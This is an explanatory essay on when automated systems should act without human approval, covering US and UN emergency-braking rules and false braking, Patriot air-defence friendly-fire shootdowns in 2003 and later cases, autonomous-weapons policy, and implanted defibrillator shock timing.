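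At high speed, automatic emergency braking must sometimes start while the driver could still swerve if it is to prevent a crash. If it waits until an attentive driver would already have swerved, it can only reduce the force of the crash. Auto GCAS, by contrast, can wait until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up and still avoid hitting the ground.

### Letting the driver cancel the braking

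Designers commonly let the driver cancel automatic braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator hard. UN Regulation No. 152, the international standard that Europe uses, requires a way for the driver to interrupt it, and gives pressing the accelerator hard and using the indicator as examples. The driver may want to cancel the braking because they are about to overtake, have seen that the obstacle is harmless, or need to get clear of a truck coming up behind. Deliberately moving the wheel or pedal is also evidence that the driver is awake, which weakens the case for overriding them.

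Pedal input is not always a reliable sign of what a driver intends. A startled driver can press the wrong pedal, and a driver who has fainted may have a foot resting on the accelerator. The software therefore has to distinguish a new, deliberate input from a steady or accidental one. Because the braking is so brief, the manual override mainly helps drivers who already know what they want to do.

The US standard leaves this choice to manufacturers. In its tests, the driver lifts off the accelerator within half a second of the warning and barely moves the steering wheel, so the tests do not show how a car responds when the driver tries to override the braking by accelerating or steering.

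### The US standard

Congress ordered a rule on emergency braking in 2021, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued it in May 2024. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), usually known as FMVSS 127, covers cars, vans and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. The system must warn the driver and brake for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h.

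The test speeds are lower, but in every test the car must avoid touching the target:

| Target | Speed of the test car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without driver braking | Day |
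| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

In the tests with driver braking, a machine presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h would need about 98 metres to stop, roughly twice the distance of a full emergency stop, so the system has to detect that the driver is not braking hard enough.

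In the tightest permitted layout of the child test, the mannequin emerges about 2.2 metres from the centre of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h, so it reaches the centre about 1.6 seconds later. A car at 50 km/h needs to be braking fully for about the last 0.9 seconds, which leaves about 0.7 seconds to detect the child, decide and build up brake pressure. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would hardly have touched the pedal before the mannequin reached the centre.

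NHTSA explains its choices in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Under the carmakers' voluntary agreement, a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, but most deaths, injuries and damage come from crashes at higher speeds. The agency tests pedestrian braking in the dark because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen then. It expected most cars to need only better software and about 5 percent to need a second sensor as well, at a total cost of $354 million a year. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

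### The dispute over avoiding all contact

Most carmakers and suppliers who commented accepted that cars should avoid collisions at low speeds, but wanted the standard to require only that they slow down at higher speeds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their main US trade group, proposed that cars should avoid pedestrians at up to 30 km/h. In tests at higher speeds, a car could still hit the pedestrian mannequin, but at no more than 25 km/h. The Alliance said this limit would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10 percent. Mitsubishi argued that hitting another car at 10 km/h is about as safe for the occupants as not hitting it.

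NHTSA replied that hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable at any speed. It also agreed with safety groups that the tests take place in nearly ideal conditions, on a dry track with clean sensors and no fog or low sun. A car that only just avoids the target there may well hit something on a wet road. NHTSA has the better argument on this point, because a standard that allows contact in such good conditions leaves no margin for ordinary roads.

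The manufacturers had a stronger argument about side effects. Honda, Nissan and others said that avoiding all contact at high speed would force the system to brake earlier, when its detection of what is ahead is less reliable and the driver might still steer clear. Honda gave the example of a car parked on the right where the road bends left. From a distance, the parked car appears to be straight ahead. Bosch, which supplies such systems, reported that above about 75 km/h it was hard to combine data from several sensors consistently and early enough to avoid the obstacle.

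NHTSA answered that better software can work out the shape of the road and receives more data as the car gets closer. It added that swerving at high speed works only if there is an empty lane alongside and the driver has the skill to use it. That is true of many emergencies, but the trade-off remains. Better sensors make the early decision to brake more accurate, but they do not let the system delay it. At 80 km/h, a system with a 0.3-second delay must decide at least 1.7 seconds before impact to stop in time, whereas an alert driver could wait until about 0.9 seconds before impact to swerve.

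The two sides also disagreed about whether existing cars showed that the tests were achievable:

- In NHTSA's 2020 research, three of 11 vehicles avoided a stationary car at up to 72 km/h, but none passed every test.
- Of six vehicles from the 2023 model year, one avoided contact at least once in every test with a car ahead. In the hardest test, with the car in front braking, it succeeded in two runs out of five.
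- In the IIHS's own pedestrian tests of 2023 models, 33 of 194 systems avoided the mannequin every time by day, and 12 of 114 did so at night.

These results show that the required performance is possible, but not that a manufacturer could guarantee it. The standard allows no failed runs, so the best 2023 vehicle would have failed. The agency argued that the vehicle's designers had been aiming at easier tests, and that the law lets the agency set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology.

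Manufacturers also asked for repeat runs, as in NHTSA's consumer rating programme, where a car could pass by succeeding in five runs out of seven. Under that rule, a system that hits the target one time in ten would still pass about 97 percent of the time, which is very lenient for a test involving pedestrians. But a rule that allows no failures can be harsh on a good system. A system that avoids contact in 99 percent of runs still has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. NHTSA rejected repeat runs in the rule and again in November 2024, when it answered the manufacturers' petitions in the Federal Register (2024).

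### Why drivers will not get an off switch

FMVSS 127 prohibits a control whose only purpose is to switch off emergency braking. Police vehicles are an exception, because officers sometimes ram a suspect's car or drive in tight formation. A manufacturer may also let the system switch off when the driver selects low-range four-wheel drive or a towing mode, since hard braking can make a trailer without brakes jack-knife. Apart from these exceptions, the system must be on again each time the car starts, and a warning light must come on whenever it is not working properly, including when dirt blocks a sensor.

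Several manufacturers wanted NHTSA to allow a switch for turning the system off, as the UN regulation does. The National Automobile Dealers Association told NHTSA that false braking is a major source of complaints, and cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59 percent of respondents were satisfied with their systems. Others said that drivers need to turn the system off on race tracks, in car washes and near structures that regularly trigger it by mistake. NHTSA replied that a switch would lead to more deaths and that manufacturers should fix false braking instead of letting drivers avoid it.

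F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, which gave its designers a strong reason to avoid unneeded interventions. A ban on off switches in cars removes that reason. The ban makes sense for drivers who would turn the system off once and forget about it, and it protects pedestrians, who have no say in the driver's choice. But a driver whose car keeps braking at the same bridge can then only complain, get it repaired or drive another way. The regulator therefore needs to check more carefully for false braking.

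### Two tests for false braking

The standard has two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes at roadworks, which can confuse some sensors. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars parked 4.5 metres apart. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Consumer Reports wanted no automatic braking at all in these tests, because passengers notice 0.25 g and it could confuse the driver.

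Suppliers objected that they could program a car to pass any specific test, and that passing two false-braking tests would reveal little about false braking on real roads. NHTSA largely conceded the second point, describing the tests as "by no means comprehensive". It kept them to stop known problems from returning, and said that it could treat excessive false braking as a safety defect. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the tests, but they don't justify having only two. The UN regulation also covers curves and turns, which NHTSA agreed are relevant. The US test conditions exclude driving under bridges or overhead signs, which can register on radar as obstacles on the road.

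A manufacturer has to avoid contact in eight kinds of scenario across a wide range of speeds, but false braking in only two, at one speed. This imbalance matters because the contact tests reward early braking. An engineer who is unsure whether a car will pass could make it brake sooner, and the two false-braking tests might not detect the unnecessary braking that results.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

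The Alliance challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. In August 2026, the official text of the standard still contained the no-contact tests and a deadline of 1 September 2029.

On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. This is still a proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound final. It is open to comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date remains the law until the agency adopts it. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add a way to check that cars detect their own malfunctions.

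The agency's reason is that 2025 models still could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light in early tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In 2024 the agency had cited rapid improvement between the 2020 and 2023 models as evidence that 2029 was achievable. The newer results support the manufacturers on the timetable, but they do not show that the requirement itself is wrong.

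Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and safety organisations, notes that manufacturers already had more than five years and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of the system. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too. However, many of the systems already in new cars may meet only the older, low-speed requirements, which makes the 90 percent figure weaker evidence than it sounds. If the agency's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 700 more deaths over time, minus any prevented by manufacturers meeting the standard early.

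Europe chose a less strict standard than the United States and applied it sooner. The European Union has required all new cars to brake automatically for other vehicles since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. UN Regulation No. 152 permits some contact at higher speeds and allows repeat test runs. A driver can switch the system off with at least two deliberate actions, but it comes back on when the car next starts. NHTSA refused to adopt these rules because it said they would protect the public less. A car built to the US standard probably does protect people better, but the European rule can save more lives for several years because it is already in force and the US rule is not.

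### Crashes prevented

The evidence is strongest for rear-end crashes. NHTSA cites an IIHS estimate that automatic braking halves them, which comes from a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of the institute. Cicchino used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014 to compare cars whose buyers had chosen the system with the same models without it. She counted crashes per insured vehicle per year and adjusted for other influences on crash risk. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 percent less often, and cars with a warning and automatic braking 50 percent less often. Such crashes that injured someone fell by 20 percent with the warning alone and by 56 percent with both.

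The difference between warning and braking fits Inagaki and Sheridan's model, in which a warning helps only if the driver responds. But the difference doesn't measure human delay alone, because the two groups also had different car models and sensors. People who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this.

Later data reduce that concern, because manufacturers have since made the system standard on most cars. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with the US government, published a much larger study in 2025. It found that the system prevented 46 percent of rear-end crashes in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. Results from different periods and data are similar, so the system very likely prevents about half of rear-end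 crashes.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. The IIHS estimated in 2022 that the system reduced pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. It found a reduction of about a third in daylight and on lit roads at night, but no difference on unlit roads after dark, when the car was turning, or on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more. The 2025 partnership study estimated a reduction of only 9 percent, for a category that also includes cyclists.

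An average of 25 percent could therefore overstate the number of deaths prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system prevents a third of pedestrian deaths in daylight and on lit roads, and none on unlit roads. If half of all pedestrian deaths happen on unlit roads, the system would prevent only one in six of these deaths overall. This is a good reason for FMVSS 127 to include tests in which the car's headlights are almost the only light, and a reason to regret the delay of those tests, since the 2025 models still struggled in low light.

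### Braking for no reason

Drivers call unneeded automatic braking "phantom braking". In late 2021 Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. In February 2022, NHTSA opened two investigations into larger groups of cars. One covered about 416,000 Teslas, after 354 complaints of unexpected braking while using driver assistance. Driver assistance includes cruise control, so not all of the braking was emergency braking. The other investigation covered about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, after 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. By April 2024 the Honda investigation had grown to nearly 3 million vehicles, with dozens of alleged crashes and injuries.

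These numbers are small compared with the injuries the system prevents. Complaints can alert investigators to a problem with a car model, but they are a poor measure of how often false braking happens. Most drivers whose car brakes for a moment do not report it to the government, and those who do often cannot tell an erroneous activation from a nuisance activation.

Crash records are also of limited use for identifying phantom braking. NHTSA's description of how its databases classify rear-end crashes includes whether the vehicle ahead was stopped, moving more slowly or decelerating, but it does not distinguish a driver braking for a real hazard from an automated system braking for a shadow. A crash caused by phantom braking may look like any other case of a driver following too closely.

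Researchers can get around this by also counting how often equipped cars are hit from behind, as Cicchino did in a 2017 study. Cars with a warning and automatic braking were struck from behind 20 percent more often than the same models without them. Suppose that cars without the system rear-end other cars 100 times and are rear-ended 100 times. The system would cut the crashes in which they strike another car to 50 and raise those in which they are struck to 120. The total would fall from 200 to 170, a risk ratio of 0.85 rather than the headline figure of 0.5.

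That calculation probably makes the system look worse than it is. Some of the additional crashes must have happened when a car correctly braked and the one behind did not stop in time. These crashes should become rarer as more cars have automatic braking. The calculation also gives a small bump from behind the same weight as a much more serious high-speed crash that the system prevented. But it shows how much the result can depend on which crashes a study includes, and people quote the 50 percent figure far more often than the 20 percent one.

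The official estimate of the rule's value also omits people hurt by false braking. The summary in the 2024 rule compares only the lives saved and injuries prevented with the cost of software and hardware. The harm from false braking may well be too small to change the conclusion, since the projected benefits are worth at least 17 times the costs. But the agency had no good figure for that harm, and in November 2026 it was still asking the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

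If cars recorded what their sensors detected whenever they braked automatically, investigators could check a sample and estimate how often the braking was unnecessary. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration considered a data-storage requirement as an alternative to the false-braking tests, but its safety standard FMVSS 127 does not include one.

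## Patriot air defence and the 2003 shootings of friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system, like automatic braking in cars, acts on alarms that people have little time to check. A car that brakes for no reason rarely kills anyone, but Patriot responds by firing a missile. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the system's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the missiles did any damage. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

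### Why missile defence needs automation

A crew has little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Suppose, using invented figures, that a radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres per second, and that the battery must hit it at least 15 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point after about 57 seconds. An interceptor averaging one kilometre per second takes 15 seconds to get there, so the crew has about 42 seconds to identify the missile and decide. If six missiles arrive together and the crew deals with them one by one, it has about seven seconds for each.

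Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, which is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer classifies each object the radar tracks but fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, which corresponds to level six, the computer fires unless the operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, in later years at the US Army Research Laboratory. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Operators could stop an engagement but had few ways to influence how the computer reached its decisions.

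The automatic mode came from an older system called Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had few friendly objects to hit by mistake at that altitude, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower airspace, which it shares with friendly aircraft. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that its software handled unusual or ambiguous cases too poorly for automatic use against aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

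That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootings, and Hawley says the Army came away overconfident in the system. In the same war, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

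### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. Britain's inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, reconstructed how this happened:

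1. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and showed it coming straight at the battery.
2. The battery sent an electronic challenge from its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It got no reply.
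3. The crew had about one minute to decide. It fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The computer was working as designed, so its alarm was a nuisance activation, which rarely endangers anyone when it happens in a cockpit.

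The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. A reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the classification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used, but those codes would have helped only if that part of the Tornado's equipment still worked.

The crew also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if it had seen that picture.

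The crew did not need to fire as soon as it did. The board found that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified had the crew waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Firing early leaves time for a second shot if the first one misses, but means deciding with less information. Auto GCAS gains much of its accuracy by waiting until the last second, and Patriot doctrine gave up part of that advantage even when a crew had a minute available.

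According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators from US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training and operation. The British account explains more, since some aircraft in any large air campaign will have a broken transponder.

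### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The computer could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported White's aircraft to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported that a missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The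 centre ordered two missiles launched, and White was killed.

Hawley describes that order differently. The officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know which mode they were in or forgot. The two accounts are compatible if the investigators treated the instruction as an order to fire, and Hawley agrees that it amounted to one.

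The standby arrangement was supposed to add a review, but it combined readying a launcher and firing it into a single step. In automatic mode, a crew could not ready a launcher without firing it.

In Hawley's account, there was no missile and radar interference had created a false track, which makes this an erroneous activation. The interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, searched for the ballistic missile, did not find one and hit the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". If that happened here, agreement between two batteries was poor evidence of a missile, because the same interference could mislead both. Similarly, on Lufthansa 1829, two frozen sensors gave matching false readings, and the system rejected the correct reading from the third.

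An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures, but their public summary did not describe the violations. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

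### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq and that many training exercises had revealed the problem beforehand. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither fixed this flaw nor taught operators about it.

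Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode. In the years that followed, the Army cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. In 2004, one of the lead technical specialists on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Pilots knew of the danger too. In his last e-mail home, described by UPI (2003), White named avoiding American Patriots as a top concern. On 25 March, between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. Under the same time pressure, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

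*Machine Failing* counts all three incidents against 12 Patriot engagements, a rate of 25 percent. But the battery did not fire in the F-16 incident, so Hawley's count of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is a better measure of Patriot's own errors.

### Why the power to veto did little

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right time. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley worked on the study that followed and concluded that a crew without adequate training turns Patriot into "a de facto fully automated system", even if its operators have formal authority to intervene.

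One reason is that operators, like other people who supervise a reliable machine, notice trouble late. They also lose skill because the computer does most of the work they would otherwise practise. Training did not make up for this, because crews learned set drills and were tested on following procedures, not on judging whether the computer was wrong.

Operators also need a reason to use a veto. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an incoming missile and an unanswered IFF challenge, and had almost no other information. To stop the engagement while apparently under attack, the crew would have had to reject this evidence from a system the Army had told it to trust. More experience alone might not have changed the outcome. *Machine Failing* argues that even expert operators would have had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information on which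 to do so.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley's findings suggest that more control would help little without those supports. Hawley does not oppose automatic fire in every case, because operators who distrust the computer and insist on checking each target could be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. The same crew has the difficult task of trusting the system during such an attack and doubting it on an ordinary night with friendly aircraft overhead.

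In the 30 days of the Iraq war that the board studied, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged enemy ballistic missiles only nine times. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only about one for every 20,500 sorties, but because real targets were so rare, it was also 18 percent of Patriot engagements. The board said the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to this war.

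### When a false alarm costs as much as a miss

A pilot can cancel an unneeded automatic pull-up, and a driver can usually drive on after an unneeded automatic stop, but a Patriot operator can abort a missile only during its short flight. A ground-avoidance system does nothing if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, whereas Patriot treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. This was logical, because an enemy missile would not reply, but it meant that a broken transponder on a friendly aircraft also counted as evidence for firing.

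The braking model weighs the expected loss from late human responses against the expected loss from false alarms. If a false alarm costs as much as a miss, the two costs cancel out. With *p* as the share of genuine alarms and *r* as the chance that a person responds in time, the machine should then act without waiting only when

*p* × (1 − *r*) > 1 − *p*

If half the alarms or fewer are genuine, this condition cannot hold, even if no person would ever respond in time, so a shortage of time does not justify automatic fire.

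Ten of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those targets were real ballistic missiles. With *p* at 0.9, automatic fire is the better choice unless crews would respond in time in at least 89 percent of cases, which is a lot to expect in under a minute. The remaining engagement was against a supposed anti-radiation missile and destroyed the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate *p*, but it doesn't support firing quickly at that kind of target.

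These shares come from shots fired rather than from all alarms, so the true values of *p* may be lower. The harm from each kind of error also varies. The Scud at Dhahran killed 28 people and the two shootings of 2003 killed three, so a miss can be worse than a false alarm. But in 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The model also assumes that a person would reject the false alarms, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reviewed the computer's classification and accepted it.

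### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so Hawley believes this removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that required a response, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

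The Army changed its software, displays and chain of command to increase oversight of engagement decisions. It began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved on to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of later software, similar errors still occurred, especially when events did not follow the script.

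The British recommendations were easier to carry out. They included a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after takeoff. Both would reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a battery has to identify without an IFF reply.

### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

The most similar later case happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at them. One of the cruiser's missiles hit an aircraft after its crew had ejected, and another narrowly missed the second aircraft. The ship used Aegis, a highly automated system that tracks targets and controls weapons.

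TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire wrong given the information available. They did not conclude that Aegis fired by itself. They also found that the IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly, and the operators on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and also affected other ships. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shooting.

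U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, weak backup from the crew and poor cohesion, but does not mention the software. There is support for both the human and the software explanations. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the identification systems worked. The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even though "Stop shooting at us" had come over the radio.

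*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares Patriot with Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on doctrine and training. The Gettysburg case shows that doctrine has limits. The ship's captain made the decision to fire, but a person who relies on the same faulty identification data as the machine can repeat its mistake.

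Three American F-15s were shot down in a larger incident in March 2026. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18, so automated air defence probably had little to do with it.

### The rules today

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the revision kept the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A Patriot in automatic mode fits that definition. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, but it requires senior officials to review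 many of them.

Defences against attacks too fast for people to counter are exempt from that review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases and their personnel. It also covers weapons that defend drones or crewed vehicles and ships. The targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. But a crewed aircraft is still equipment, so this limit would not obviously have protected the Tornado.

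The exemption makes sense for a ballistic missile attack, but it relies on a supervising operator. Hawley found that the older requirement for "positive human control" of air defences often meant little more than having someone at the controls. The directive does call for training and procedures suited to each system, which could make supervision more effective if the armed services give crews enough time to learn. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

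No international rules yet apply specifically to such weapons. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be legally binding. Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty. In November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start drafting rules. Requiring that a person be able to stop the weapon would not by itself prevent shootings like those of 2003, because Patriot crews already had that power.

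## Medicine: implanted defibrillators and AI that works without a doctor's check

Patriot operators had about a minute to use their veto, but a person whose heart has stopped pumping has neither the time nor a veto. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device that sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire leading into the heart. When it detects a rhythm that is likely to kill, it shocks the heart without anyone's approval. Newer medical software reads scans and renews prescriptions. Doctors usually have hours or days for these tasks, so the argument for removing their check is that the software is accurate or that there are too few doctors.

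### How a defibrillator decides to shock

The deadliest heart rhythms arise in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood. The patient faints within seconds. The chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent with each minute without a shock, so an ambulance often arrives too late.

The ICD works in stages:

1. It measures the time between heartbeats.
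2. It checks whether the heart rate has stayed above a programmed limit for a programmed time.
3. Many models then compare the shape or timing of the beats with normal ones, to judge whether the fast rhythm started above the ventricles. Such rhythms are rarely lethal.
4. For some rhythms the device first tries a short burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless and can restore a normal beat.
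5. If the dangerous rhythm continues, the device charges and delivers a shock.

A doctor chooses the rate and the waiting time in advance. Holding a magnet over most models suspends the shocks, so bystanders and medical staff can override the device, but a patient who has fainted cannot.

Doctors call a shock inappropriate when the patient had no dangerous rhythm. Many inappropriate shocks are nuisance activations, because the heart is beating fast and the device is following its settings. Electrical noise from a broken wire can cause an erroneous activation.

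MADIT II, a trial published in 2002, showed that implanted defibrillators (ICDs) benefit people with weak hearts after a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2 percent of patients with an ICD died, compared with 19.8 percent of those without one. But about 11.5 percent of those with an ICD received at least one inappropriate shock. More than 80 percent of these cases came from rhythms that began above the ventricles, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, and the shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death.

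That association does not prove that the shocks killed people, because a failing heart is also more likely to develop the rhythms that wrongly trigger the device. Shocks could plausibly cause deaths, though, because a shock can injure heart muscle or set off a dangerous rhythm.

### Waiting longer: the MADIT-RIT trial

Doctors used to program ICDs to act fast. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death and accepted more inappropriate shocks as the price. The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested that belief. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

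| Setting | When the device treated a fast rhythm | Patients given inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 34 of 514 (6.6%) |
| High rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

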